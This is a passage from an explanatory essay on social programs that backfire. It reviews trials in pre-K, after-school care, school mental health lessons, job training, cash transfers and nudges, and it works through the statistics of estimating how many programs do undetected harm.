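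Even the smaller figure for math, –0.18 SD, is worse than the lowest result in Lortie-Forgues and Inglis's collection.

Whether this counts as a backfire depends on the aim and the year used to judge it. Tennessee wanted children to be ready for kindergarten, and they were. Advocates of public pre-K also expect it to improve later achievement and behavior, and by that standard Tennessee's program backfired. Evaluators who stopped after one year would have reported a clear success.

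Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps in test scores. If the program made no difference, a gap as large as the one in English would arise only about twice in 1,000 trials, and one as large as the gap in math would be even rarer. Other researchers reanalyzed the data through third grade with a different statistical model and got similar results.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers had no test scores from before pre-K for the full sample, although the groups matched closely on age, sex, ethnicity and native language. They did test 1,076 children whose parents agreed, and in this subgroup the children with and without offers started with similar scores. By sixth grade, the effect of the offer in this subgroup was –0.09 SD in English, –0.11 SD in math and –0.08 SD in science. These effects are also negative but smaller than in the full sample, and with so many fewer children they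 would probably not be significant on their own. The true harm may be somewhat less than the full-sample estimates.

The evidence on behavior and special education is weaker. Some children left the state's public schools, so their records were incomplete. When Durkin and colleagues filled the gaps with statistical estimates, the test results barely changed, but the differences in special education and major offenses shrank and were no longer statistically significant. More special education also might not mean that children were doing worse. Most pre-K classrooms are in elementary schools, so staff had an extra year to notice children who needed help, and children generally keep the designation for several years. Durkin and colleagues also corrected two supplementary tables in which they had coded the treatment backward, but the main results come from other models.

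Among the children in the tested subgroup who did not attend Tennessee's preschool program, 63% stayed home with a parent, relative or other caregiver, and about a third went to Head Start, a private center or both.

Tennessee's pre-K program met nine of the ten quality standards then set by the National Institute for Early Education Research (NIEER), and its first-year gains compared well with those in more than a dozen other states. Dale Farran, one of the researchers, blames an overly academic style of teaching. In Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*, she warns against making pre-K "a grade below kindergarten". Brookings' *As many states look to expand pre-K programs* mentions the same possibility, and notes that teachers already rated the pre-K children's work skills as weaker by the end of first grade. The trial did not compare teaching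 styles, so it can't confirm this explanation.

One finding suggests that later schooling matters. Pre-K had a positive effect on third-grade scores among the roughly 12% of children who went on to better schools and had better teachers there. But this group is small and the researchers selected it by what happened after pre-K, so the comparison is weaker than the main one.

Tennessee's trial, the only randomized trial of a statewide program, does not show that public pre-K generally does harm. In Boston, where a lottery allotted places at popular sites, Durkin and colleagues report that lottery winners and losers did equally well in third grade. This is a weak test of preschool itself, because only about 3% of the losers attended no preschool. In the national Head Start trial, early gains in language and literacy disappeared by the end of kindergarten but did not clearly turn into losses.

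The Tennessee children are now old enough to have finished high school, so their graduation rates could show whether the harm lasted. Vanderbilt University, which runs the study, planned to follow them through high school, but the team shifted its focus to the effects of the pandemic. The grant ended in June 2025, and the Institute of Education Sciences' *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19* lists only the 2022 paper as a publication.

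Tennessee has kept the program. NIEER (2026) reports that it enrolled 17,501 children in 2024–25 at a cost of about $85.5 million. The institute's director, Steve Barnett, praises the state's efforts to raise quality and wants a new evaluation to see whether they have worked. A new evaluation seems warranted, since the existing results come from classrooms of more than 15 years ago. But the program already met nine of the ten standards at the time, so a program can score well on such standards and still do harm.

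### Safer after school, but in more trouble

The 21st Century Community Learning Centers program pays for after-school activities. According to the Institute of Education Sciences, Congress increased its funding tenfold in the three fiscal years before an evaluation of the program began in 1999, and funding reached $1 billion a year in 2002.

James-Burdumy, Dynarski and colleagues randomly assigned elementary school pupils at 26 centers in 12 districts to an after-school program or a control group (*When Schools Stay Open Late*, 2005). The pupils in the program felt safer after school, but their academic results did not improve, and they misbehaved more. They had higher rates of suspension and other disciplinary problems than the control group, according to Anderson in *Proven programs are the exception, not the rule*.

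The Institute of Education Sciences lists no difference in how often children in the program looked after themselves or got help with homework. Mostly, the program had other adults watch children whom parents or siblings would otherwise have watched, which may be why the children's schoolwork did not improve.

This after-school trial would count as a null result in a review of academic outcomes, a backfire in a review of children's behavior, and a success in a review of how safe children felt. The behavior finding deserves attention because the comparison was randomized, but one trial can't show that after-school programs in general make children behave worse.

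### Mental health lessons for everyone

Many schools teach whole classes, including pupils who have no symptoms, how to handle stress and difficult emotions. Psychologists call these lessons universal. The lessons are meant to prevent problems without singling anyone out.

School programs against depression and anxiety seem to help a little on average, at least at first. *School-based depression and anxiety prevention programs* (Werner-Seidler, Spanos and colleagues, 2021) combined 118 trials and found improvements of about 0.2 standard deviations right after the programs ended. The review included programs for pupils already at risk, which worked better against depression than universal ones. *School-based interventions to prevent anxiety and depression in children and young people* (Caldwell, Davies and colleagues, 2019) compared different types of program and found little evidence that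 any of them prevented either condition. Neither review's averages show how many programs made pupils worse.

The MYRIAD trial in Britain gives the clearest null result. It randomly assigned 84 schools with more than 8,000 pupils to mindfulness lessons or the usual social and emotional teaching (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022, *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training*). A year later, the two groups' risk of depression differed by 0.005 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from –0.05 to 0.06, so a meaningful average benefit or harm is very unlikely.

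The average may still hide harm to some pupils. A companion paper, *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence* (2022), found that pupils who already had more mental health problems did slightly worse with mindfulness lessons than without them. These were the pupils the lessons should have helped most, but like most subgroup findings, this is a warning rather than a firm result.

The evidence of harm is more direct for WISE Teens, an Australian course of eight lessons adapted from dialectical behavior therapy, which teaches people to manage intense emotions. In *Investigating the efficacy of a Dialectical behaviour therapy-based universal intervention*, Harvey and colleagues (2023) compared 563 pupils who took the course with 508 who had ordinary classes. The pupils were about 13 and a half on average. Right after the course, those who took it had anxiety 0.28 SD worse (interval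 0.14 to 0.41) and depression 0.22 SD worse (0.08 to 0.35) than those who didn't. No outcome improved on average.

The course was not randomly assigned, so unmeasured differences between the groups might account for some of this. The harm also seems to have been brief, since most of the differences had faded by the follow-up. Pupils who had taken the course still reported poorer relationships with their parents, but those gaps were about 0.16 SD, with intervals that came within 0.02 of zero. The study measured so many outcomes that such marginal results could easily be due to chance.

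Pupils who practiced the skills more at home tended to do better. The course might work when pupils take it seriously, or pupils who were already coping well might have found it easier to practice. Harvey and colleagues advise against offering the course in its current form to all young adolescents. The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research, notes that some longer programs based on the same therapy, with 20 to 30 sessions, may have helped, while others did not.

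These trials have started a debate about whether schools should teach such lessons. Foulkes and Stringaris (2023) argue in *Do no harm* that researchers should take the possibility of harm seriously and measure it. Asking healthy teenagers to examine their negative thoughts might lead some to dwell on them, or to see ordinary unhappiness as a disorder. Pupils could also report more symptoms only because they notice them more, and a questionnaire can't distinguish this from becoming more anxious.

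The critics have a good case against giving untested courses to every pupil, but not yet for the claim that universal lessons usually do harm. The largest trial found no average effect, and the clearest sign of harm comes from a non-randomized study whose main effects faded.

### Job programs that look worse before they look better

Unlike Tennessee's pre-K, which looked good at first and bad later, job programs often look better over time. In *What Works?*, Card, Kluve and Weber (2018) reviewed over 200 studies of training, job search help, wage subsidies and similar programs around the world. Participants' employment rate was 1.6 percentage points higher than the comparison group's in the first year after the program, 5.4 points higher in the second year and 8.7 points after that.

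People in a training course have less time to look for work, so they can fall behind at first. A study that ends early may therefore report harm from a program that later helps. The reported gains may also be somewhat too large, because only about a fifth of the estimates came from randomized trials, and people who complete a course may be unusually motivated.

The average also combines programs with very different effects. Temporary public-sector jobs had negligible or even negative effects on later employment, while training did better, especially in the longer run.

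One of the clearest backfires occurred in an experiment in Dayton, Ohio. Around 1980, officials gave some welfare recipients a voucher that entitled any employer who hired them to a subsidy. Burtless (1985), in *Are Targeted Wage Subsidies Harmful?*, reports that 13% of those with vouchers found jobs, compared with 21% of those without. Employers may have taken the voucher as a sign that something was wrong with the applicant. The trial had only about 800 participants and ended early, so it is much better evidence about this kind of voucher than about wage subsidies in general.

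### Welfare, cash and health

Health is one of the few subjects on which reviewers have separated null results from harm. *Can Social Policies Improve Health?* (Courtin, Kim and colleagues, 2020) covers 38 randomized trials of American social policies, including preschool, welfare reform, housing and health insurance. The trials produced 451 estimates of effects on health, but 77% came from samples too small to detect a plausible effect. Of the remaining estimates, roughly 100, 49% showed significant improvement, 44% no significant effect, and 7% significant harm.

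That 7% amounts to about seven estimates. Several can come from the same trial, so the number of harmful programs may be smaller.

Some of the clearest harm came from welfare-to-work programs, which required people on welfare to look for a job or take training. In the trials that the reviewers could combine, participants had lower odds of rating their health as good (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.66 to 0.90). If 70% of people would have rated their health as good without the program, about 64% would with it. These programs set out to raise employment, so worse health is a side effect and not a backfire. Programs that gave people income or health insurance improved self-rated health.

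The same distinction matters for guaranteed income, which American researchers have tested in several recent trials. In the largest, 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that the larger payments led people to work one to two hours less per week. This is a drawback of the policy, but it would be a backfire, as critics claim it is, only if the aim were to get people to work more. Recipients lost far less in earnings than they gained in payments, and some presumably valued the free time.

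The benefits were also modest. Recipients felt less stressed in the first year but not in the second, and their physical health did not improve. In another trial, Baby's First Years, mothers of newborns received either $333 or $20 a month, and the main measures of their children's development at age four did not differ significantly between the two groups. These look like null results rather than evidence of harm.

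In one study, one-time payments may have slightly reduced self-reported well-being. In *How Effective Is (More) Money?* (2022), Jaroszewicz and colleagues gave more than 5,000 poor Americans $2,000, $500 or nothing. People who got money spent more, but they did not report better finances, health or peace of mind over the next 15 weeks, and some of their answers were more negative than those of people who got nothing. The researchers suspect that a sum too small to solve people's problems made them think more about what they still could not afford. It is hard to believe that the recipients were worse off in every sense, since they had more money to use as they liked.

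### Foreign aid and nudges

In *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020), Eva Vivalt, who later led the study of work and guaranteed income, examined how well the results of one study of a development program predict those of another. Her collection of results, one of the largest of its kind, has about 15,000 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of program, such as cash transfers, deworming and microcredit.

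Studies of a program do not reliably predict its effects elsewhere. For a typical combination of program and outcome, a forecast based on other studies would get the direction of the effect right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This does not mean that 39% of programs do harm, because many of the misses may be sign errors, in which chance gives an estimate the wrong direction. But some of the disagreement is real, since effects varied with who ran the program. Government programs tended to have smaller effects than those run by charities or researchers. A program that helped in one country may do nothing in another, or occasionally backfire.

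Microcredit, or small loans to poor people, partly backfired in a trial in the Philippines. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* (Karlan and Zinman, 2011) reports on the trial, in which a lender randomly chose which borderline applicants would get a loan. Borrowers ended up with fewer businesses and employees than the applicants it turned down, although supporters expect such loans to help people expand their businesses. Borrowers' well-being was also slightly lower, but they found it easier to borrow from friends and family in an emergency. Trials in six other countries later found modest benefits on average, so the Philippine result looks like an exception.

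Nudges are small changes in how governments present a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. They are cheap and reach many people, so researchers can measure their effects very precisely. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers all 126 trials run by two large American nudge units, involving over 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals.

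Much of that difference probably arises because journals prefer to publish large effects. The nudge units' records also include the disappointing trials, so they are more representative. Their average gain of 1.4 points leaves little doubt that nudges help slightly on average, but some of the nudges could still have backfired.

At least one program backfired. *The Effect of Providing Peer Information on Retirement Savings Decisions* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2015) describes a test of letters that told employees how many of their coworkers were saving for retirement. Among one group of workers who had not yet joined the savings plan, those who received this information saved less than those who received the same letter without it. Perhaps they felt so far behind that they gave up. The effect appeared in only part of the workforce.

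### How the fields compare

In reviews that count significant harm separately, it makes up 3% to 7% of results. Significant benefits are about eight times as common as significant harm in the school trials, seven times as common in the health estimates, and ten or eleven times as common in Welsh and Rocque's crime studies.

The percentages are not strictly comparable. The school figures count trials, while the health figures count estimates, several of which may cover the same people. The health figures also leave out small studies, which makes null results rarer and significant results, both good and bad, more common.

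In the table, a dash marks a field represented by an average or another summary instead of a count.

| Field | Source | Evidence | Significantly better | Null | Significantly worse | Other summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime prevention | Welsh and Rocque | 645 results | 36% | 61% | 3% | – |
| School achievement | Lortie-Forgues and Inglis | 141 trials | 23% | 74% | 3% | Average gain of 0.06 SD |
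| Health effects of US social policies | Courtin and colleagues | About 100 estimates from large enough samples | 49% | 44% | 7% | – |
| Mental health programs in schools | Werner-Seidler and colleagues | 118 trials | – | – | – | Average gain of about 0.2 SD right after the program |
| Job programs | Card, Kluve and Weber | Over 200 studies | – | – | – | Employment up 1.6 points in the first year and 8.7 points after two years |
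| Development aid | Vivalt | 635 papers | – | – | – | Other studies predict the direction of an effect 61% of the time |
| Nudges | DellaVigna and Linos | 126 trials | – | – | – | Average gain of 1.4 points |

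## How many harmful programs are hidden among the null results?

Reviews that count significant harm separately find it in 3% to 7% of results. Chance makes some harmless programs look harmful, but small trials also miss much of the real harm. The second error is probably larger, which would make the true share of harmful programs higher than these counts, though most of the missed harm is slight.

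### What chance alone would produce

Suppose none of the programs behind the 645 results in Welsh and Rocque's crime prevention count had any effect. About 16 of the results (2.5%) would still look significantly harmful in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Welsh and Rocque found 22. Chance alone would produce 22 or more about 9% of the time, so on this assumption the count is only weak evidence that crime prevention programs ever backfire.

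But the programs can't all be ineffective, because luck alone would produce only about 16 significant benefits, and there were 232. Programs that clearly help almost never show significant harm, so false findings of harm come mainly from programs that do nothing. If the studies detected 80% of the helpful programs, about 57% of the results came from programs with no effect. Those programs would produce about nine false findings of harm. The other 13 findings could reflect real harm, or bias in the quasi-experiments that supplied most of the findings of harm.

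Subtracting the flukes still leaves out any harm that the studies were too small to detect.

### How a third of programs could do harm

Now suppose that every program has some effect, good or bad, and that the true effects follow a bell curve with an average benefit of 0.05 SD and a spread (standard deviation) of 0.10 SD. Each trial has a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in its estimate, of 0.08 SD. These values are realistic for education. In the 141 school trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis collected, the average benefit was 0.06 SD and the average confidence interval was 0.30 SD wide, which implies a standard error of just under 0.08 SD.

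Write μ for the average true effect, τ for the spread and s for the standard error. Each estimate is a true effect plus a chance error, so the estimates follow a wider bell curve than the true effects, with a standard deviation of √(τ² + s²). If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

- The share of programs that are truly harmful is Φ(−μ/τ).
- The share of trials that find significant harm is Φ((−μ − 1.96s)/√(τ² + s²)).
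- The share of trials that find a significant benefit is Φ((μ − 1.96s)/√(τ² + s²)).

With the values above, the first formula gives the share of harmful programs as Φ(−0.5), or 31%. An estimate must be more than 0.157 SD from zero to be significant, so only 5% of trials find significant harm. Another 20% find a significant benefit, and 75% are null.

The result depends heavily on the spread. The table shows rounded figures for 1,000 hypothetical programs, each tested once, with a spread of 0.10 SD or 0.03 SD.

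| | Spread of 0.10 SD | Spread of 0.03 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful programs | 309 | 48 |
| Trials that find significant harm | 53 | 8 |
| Truly harmful programs among those | 50 | 2 |
| Trials that find a significant benefit | 202 | 106 |
| Null results | 745 | 887 |
| Truly harmful programs among the null results | 256 | 45 |

The average program is equally good in both columns. With the wider spread, about a third of the null results come from harmful programs, and five out of six harmful programs go undetected. With the narrower spread, only about 5% of the null results come from harmful programs.

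The share of trials that show significant harm also depends on how large the trials are. If researchers retested the programs in the first column with 16 times as many participants, the standard error would fall to 0.02, and the share would rise from 5% to about 19%.

### How to read one bad result

Suppose a trial finds that a program made outcomes worse by 0.16 SD, with a standard error of 0.08. The result is statistically significant and, taken alone, seems to imply a 98% chance that the program did harm.

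That reading assumes a flat prior, meaning that all effects, however large, were equally likely before the trial. *A Bayesian framework for interpreting impact evaluations* quotes an objection that no evidence supports treating a gain of 100 percentile points in test scores as just as likely as no gain. Past trials show that most effects are small, so an extreme estimate is probably partly due to luck.

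A better reading combines the trial's result with what other trials have found. *The BASIE (BAyeSian Interpretation of Estimates) Framework for Interpreting Findings* (Deke, Finucane and Thal, 2022) is a practical guide to doing this for education researchers. The best estimate of the true effect is m = (τ²x + s²μ)/(τ² + s²), a weighted average of the trial's result, x, and the typical program's effect, μ. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of v = √(τ²s²/(τ² + s²)). The chance that the program is truly harmful is Φ(−m/v).

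If the true effects of similar programs have a spread of 0.10 SD, the trial's own result gets 61% of the weight. The best estimate is then a harm of about 0.08 SD, half of what the trial found, and the chance that the program is truly harmful is about 89%. If the spread is 0.03 SD, the best estimate is a benefit of 0.02 SD, and the chance of harm is about 20%. A reader who sees a single alarming trial therefore needs to know how much the effects of similar programs vary.

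The correction can be even larger in real data. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) reanalyzed 42 cash transfer programs in poorer countries. It estimated that the true effects on a household's monthly consumption average a gain of $2.99 for every $100 received, with a standard deviation of $2.09. A program in Nepal appeared to lower consumption by $3.88, but its standard error was $37. After taking the other programs' results into account, the best estimate was a gain of $2.96. A program in Uganda appeared to lower consumption by $2.60, with a smaller standard error of $2.90. Its best estimate is a gain of $1.08, but the formula above gives about a 26% chance that it left households consuming less.

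The correction is only as reliable as the comparison with other programs. The average of the whole collection accounts for 99.7% of the revised figure for Nepal, so that figure contains almost no information about the Nepal program. If the program was unusual, the trial was too imprecise to show it.

### When a significant result points the wrong way

An estimate with the wrong sign is most worrying when it is statistically significant, because people then tend to believe it. Gelman and Carlin (2014) showed in *Beyond Power Calculations* that the risk of such an error depends on a trial's power, its chance of detecting the true effect. At 80% power, only about one significant result in a million has the wrong sign. The risk becomes serious when power falls below about 10%.

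Their main example is a survey of nearly 3,000 Americans in which the most attractive parents seemed more likely than others to have a girl first (56% against 48%). Earlier research on birth ratios suggested that any true difference would be well under one percentage point. Even if the true difference were a full point, a statistically significant result from a survey of this size would have a 19% chance of pointing the wrong way and would, on average, overstate the difference about eightfold.

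If a typical school program raises scores by 0.05 SD and its trial has a standard error of 0.08, the trial's power is about 10%. Roughly one in 20 statistically significant results from such trials would indicate harm, even though the program helps.

Sign errors are also much more common among reports of harm than among reports of benefit, because helpful programs outnumber harmful ones. In the first column of the earlier table, three of the 53 findings of significant harm and two of the 202 findings of benefit are wrong about the direction. In the second column, six of the eight findings of harm and one of the 106 findings of benefit are wrong. *Quantifying “Promising Trials Bias” in Randomized Controlled Trials in Education* (2022) examined 22 English school programs whose first trials looked promising, and its results fit this pattern. It found that the trials had exaggerated the benefits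 by an average of 52% or more, but that few if any of the programs were likely to be harmful.

Researchers must assume a true effect before they can calculate how often a trial would show an effect with the wrong sign. This is a weakness, because a skeptic who assumes a tiny effect can make almost any finding look unreliable. It is safer to estimate the range of true effects from a large set of trials.

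### Estimating the spread from real trials

Nobody observes true effects, only estimates that include chance errors. The estimates therefore vary more than the true effects, and charting them makes programs look more varied than they are, as CARES Blog's *Plotting distributions of site-level impact estimates* discusses. Researchers know roughly how large the chance errors are, so they can subtract the variance due to chance. In the example with a spread of 0.10 SD, the estimates would have a variance of 0.0164, of which 0.0064 is due to chance. The remaining 0.0100 is the variance of the true effects, and its square root, 0.10, is the spread.

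Random-effects meta-analysis estimates how much true effects vary across trials, allowing for differences in trial size. Most reviews report only the average effect and whether it is significant. Mathur and VanderWeele (2018) proposed in *New metrics for meta-analyses of heterogeneous effects* that reviewers also report the share of true effects beyond a chosen threshold, with a confidence interval. They point out that some effects can be large even when the average is near zero, and that strong effects in the opposite direction can occur regularly even when the average is clearly favorable.

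The largest study of this type comes from medicine. *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) took the main result of 23,551 trials and divided each estimate by its standard error. The chance errors in these ratios have a variance of one, whatever the trial measured, so the researchers could account for them and estimate how the true effects were distributed. They estimated that the typical trial had a 13% chance of detecting the true effect. Null results made up 71% of the total. An estimated 71% of these null results had the right sign, compared with 98% of significant results.

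Their figures can't show what share of medical treatments do harm. The method doesn't take into account whether a result favored the new treatment, partly because the sign of a result depends on an arbitrary choice about which group to compare with which, as *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) explains. But they do show that a null result often gives little information about whether the treatment helps or harms.

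A direct estimate for social programs comes from *Bayesian Interpretation*, a training session for evaluators in which Deke and Finucane (2022) used a meta-analysis of programs to prevent teenage pregnancy. The effects on sexual behavior averaged 0.03 SD with a spread of 0.15 SD, which puts 42% of them below zero. Deke and Finucane also gave figures for the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Education Department's collection of education studies, many of which measured outcomes that are easier to change, such as what pupils know at the end of a course.

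Two reviews of school programs meant to reduce suspensions and expulsions give the numbers needed for the same calculation. *School‐based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion* found a clear average reduction in exclusion across 37 studies. The updated review, *School‐Based Interventions for Reducing Disciplinary School Exclusion*, also examined antisocial behavior, such as fighting and bullying, and found no significant average effect across 26 studies.

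In the table, positive numbers are improvements. Apart from the 42%, the shares are calculated from the published averages and spreads.

| Outcome | Source | Average effect | Spread | Share below zero | Share worse than −0.10 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' sexual behavior | Deke and Finucane | 0.03 SD | 0.15 SD | 42% | 19% |
| Outcomes in the What Works Clearinghouse | Deke and Finucane | 0.16 SD | 0.29 SD | 29% | 18% |
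| Exclusion from school | First school exclusion review | 0.30 SD | 0.28 SD | 14% | 8% |
| Antisocial behavior at school | Updated school exclusion review | 0.06 SD | 0.33 SD | 43% | 31% |
| Consumption after cash transfers | Epanomeritakis and Viviano | $2.99 | $2.09 | 8% | – |

All of these shares are higher than the 3% to 7% that reviewers get by counting significant harm. Looking at the cash transfer programs one by one misses some of the harm. Four of the 42 had negative estimates, and Epanomeritakis and Viviano found that all four turned positive after the correction. Yet an 8% share would mean that about three of the 42 truly lowered consumption. Any given program probably helped, but it is unlikely that all 42 did. If administrative costs count against the programs, the share below zero rises to about 32%, but that increase reflects poor value for money rather than programs backfiring.

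The shares for the school programs are probably too high. The calculation treats all variation that chance can't explain as real differences between programs, including variation from bias in weak studies and from differences in how researchers measured the outcome. In the review of antisocial behavior, more than half of the variance lies between results from the same study. Leaving out that variance lowers the share of effects below zero from 43% to 38%. The average effect is also uncertain, and moving it to either end of its confidence interval changes the 43% to 28% or 58%. Studies that ignore how much pupils in the same school resemble one another understate their standard errors, which would further inflate the estimated spread of effects.

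### What the published results leave out

Publication bias can make harm look rarer or more common than it is. In the first column of the earlier table, 5% of the 1,000 trials found significant harm. If journals published every significant result but only a third of the null ones, nearly 11% of the published trials would show significant harm. If they published every significant benefit but only a third of the null and harmful results, the figure would be under 4%.

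Harmful results may be published too rarely, because developers have reason to withhold trials in which their program did damage, or too often, because a surprising backfire makes an interesting article. Statisticians can calculate how much missing studies could distort an average, as in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (2025), but such methods give a range and don't recover the missing results.

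Trials also miss harm that nobody measures. *Scoping review*, by Guzman Holst, Davis and colleagues, covers more than 30 years of research on group mental health programs in schools. Studies reported a negative outcome for only about 9% of the programs, but the figure was 33% among high-quality studies. Most papers gave no details of adverse events. One interpretation is that careful researchers find harm that others overlook.

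Careful researchers may also make more comparisons, which makes them more likely to find harm by chance. A study that tested 16 unrelated outcomes would have a one-in-three chance of finding significant harm in at least one of them even if the program did nothing. *Debate*, a later article by some of the same researchers, notes that about half of the negative outcomes came from subgroups, where flukes are especially common. So the 33% is not an estimate of how many programs do harm overall, but the gap between 9% and 33% is a good reason to doubt that a program is harmless just because a weaker study didn't report harm.

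An unremarkable average effect can also hide harm to some participants. In a Bosnian trial of small loans, *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (2024) finds that the loans lowered income for at least 10.8% and at most 94.6% of households. Some losses are expected when people borrow to invest. The range is so wide because an ordinary trial reveals little about how a program affects each individual.

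Short follow-ups can make programs look better or worse than they turn out to be, as Tennessee's pre-kindergarten program and the job training studies showed. When effects fade, a longer follow-up makes both benefits and harms harder to detect. For example, *Debate* cites average benefits of less than 0.1 SD after more than a year for school programs against depression and anxiety that gave lessons to all pupils.

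### Slight harm and serious harm

A program that lowers test scores by 0.01 SD is harmful by the definition used so far, but no parent or teacher would notice. In the example with a spread of 0.10 SD, 309 of the 1,000 programs do harm, but only 67 do more than 0.10 SD of harm and six do more than 0.20. In the earlier school absence example, 0.10 SD is one extra day missed per year. Trials would find significant harm in 29 of the 67, so about 38 would be among the 745 null results. A third of the null results come from programs that do some harm, but only one in 20 comes from a program that does more than 0.10 SD of harm.

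Researchers can test for serious harm directly. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a critique of Gelman and Carlin's approach, recommends testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum size instead of whether it differs from zero. Small trials would struggle to meet this standard. With a standard error of 0.08, an estimate would have to be worse than −0.26 SD to establish harm of more than 0.10 SD. Only about eight of the 1,000 trials would establish harm that large, although 67 of the programs cause it.

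The school trials are the best place to apply the distinction, since all of them were randomized and none went unpublished. If their true effects follow a bell curve with an average of 0.06 SD and a spread of 0.08 SD, about 21% of trials should show a significant benefit and 3% significant harm, close to the actual 23% and 3%. In that case, about 23% of the programs do some harm, but only 2% do more than 0.10 SD of harm.

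The results fit equally well with a very different account, in which 76% of the programs had no effect and the other 24% raised scores by 0.25 SD. About 24% of trials would then find a significant benefit and 2% significant harm. The average effect would again be 0.06 SD, but none of the programs would be harmful. So we can't tell from these results whether a quarter of the programs do harm or none do. Any estimate of the share that do harm depends on the assumed distribution of effects, because a small harm and no effect look almost the same in a trial.

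Trials are more likely to detect serious harm. A typical trial in this collection would have about a 74% chance of detecting a program that set pupils back by 0.2 SD, roughly the effect on math scores of being offered a place in Tennessee's pre-kindergarten program. If many programs were that harmful, far more than four of the 141 trials would have found significant harm. Even if the true rate at which trials find significant harm were 7%, the top of the plausible range, and about two percentage points of that were false positives from programs with no effect, only about 7% of programs could be doing that much damage. The actual share is probably lower, since chance alone could account for most or all of the four findings of harm.

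## Why do some programs backfire, and can it be foreseen?

The school trials suggest that at most about 7% of programs set people back seriously. If those programs share a recognizable feature, designers could reject them before anyone tries them.

Researchers have proposed several ways a program can do harm, but a program backfires only if that harm outweighs the good it does.

### Deviancy training

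A discussion group for teenagers who get into trouble could backfire in this way. One boy brags about shoplifting and the others laugh. The laughter rewards him, so he brags again and others join in. Some start meeting outside the group, and in time they break more rules. These steps depend on imitation and reward, which *When Being Bad Feels Good*, a review of research on positive emotion and antisocial behavior, describes as the basis of the model.

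In *When interventions harm*, Dishion, McCord and Poulin (1999) argued that programs can trigger this process by bringing troubled teenagers together. They relied on the Cambridge-Somerville experiment, whose evidence about summer camps is doubtful, and on an experiment with the Adolescent Transitions Program, which Dishion and his colleagues had designed in Oregon to prevent drug use and delinquency.

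Dishion and Andrews (1995), in *Preventing escalation in problem behaviors with high risk young adolescents*, tested a 12-week program for 11- to 14-year-olds whose parents reported problems in at least four areas, such as schoolwork, mood or friends who used drugs. They randomly assigned 119 families to groups for parents, groups for teenagers, both, or materials to study at home. They also recruited another 39 families as a comparison group, without random assignment. The teenagers' groups used discussion and role-play to practice skills such as managing emotions and refusing drugs.

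The program seemed to work at first, since families argued less. But a year later, the teenagers who had met in groups were smoking more and behaving worse at school. After three years, they reported twice as much tobacco use as the others, and their teachers reported 75% more delinquency, according to *Grouping High-Risk Youths for Prevention May Harm More Than Help* (Williams, 2003), an article from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse. The team had videotaped the sessions, and Williams writes that what the teenagers said to one another before and after sessions, and during breaks, undid the benefits of the sessions.

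Weiss, Caron and colleagues (2005) made the most thorough challenge in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth*, pointing out that much of the evidence from the program was statistically weak. The table gives the results for all teenagers who met in groups, with or without a parents' group. "Marginal" means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 5% to 10% of the time.

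| Follow-up | Delinquency reported by teachers | Smoking reported by teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| End of program | No effect | Significantly worse |
| 1 year | Significantly worse | Significantly worse |
| 2 years | Marginally worse | Marginally worse |
| 3 years | Marginally worse | Significantly worse |

The 75% difference in delinquency after three years was only marginally significant. The trial was small, with 119 families. If they were split evenly, each arm had about 30, and a difference between two arms would have to reach about 0.5 standard deviations to be significant.

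Other measures did not clearly confirm the harm. Parents reported no significant change in their children's behavior in the first year. Williams says that breath tests confirmed the smoking reports, but Weiss and colleagues, who asked Dishion, report that the breath test results pointed in the same direction but were not statistically significant. Williams also says that the researchers randomly assigned all 158 teenagers, but 39 of them were added later without random assignment. Weiss and his colleagues suspected a problem with the comparison groups, because the parents' groups had so little effect and that kind of training usually works. The trial's researchers thought of deviancy training only after seeing the results, so the trial could suggest the idea but was a poor test of it.

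Weiss and colleagues had a more basic objection. Teenagers who qualify for such a program probably have delinquent friends already, and teenagers spend about a third of their waking hours with peers, or roughly 450 hours over 12 weeks. A group that met for an hour and a half a week would add 18 hours, or 4%. The objection is strong but not decisive, because an hour in the group may influence teenagers more than an hour with friends elsewhere. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that teenagers might bond by defying the adult in charge, and that nobody had compared the two settings directly.

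They also reviewed other studies cited as evidence of deviancy training. In one experiment, a juvenile court randomly assigned young offenders to group counseling, tutoring, a volunteer probation officer or the usual services. Volunteers with almost no training ran all three programs. The young people in group counseling had more contact with the police than those who got the usual services. But so did those who had their own volunteer probation officer, and those with a tutor reported more delinquency, so the harm, if it was real, was not limited to group counseling.

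Weiss and colleagues ran 18 new tests of the theory on 66 studies of therapy for children with conduct problems, and 17 did not support it. Treatments that included a peer group improved behavior by 0.79 SD on average, and the others by 0.68 SD. Estimates pointed toward harm in 8% of the treatments with a peer group and 12% of those without. The theory predicts the most damage in groups made up entirely of aggressive or delinquent 10- to 14-year-olds, but behavior in those groups still improved by 0.52 SD on average, and one estimate in 11 was negative.

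These averages are suspiciously high compared with the 0.06 SD average in the 141 school trials, and Weiss and colleagues' charts showed that unfavorable results were missing from the literature on both kinds of treatment. Most of the groups also followed a structured course in behavioral skills, so the analysis is weak evidence about camps, youth clubs and other places where adults mostly leave teenagers to talk among themselves.

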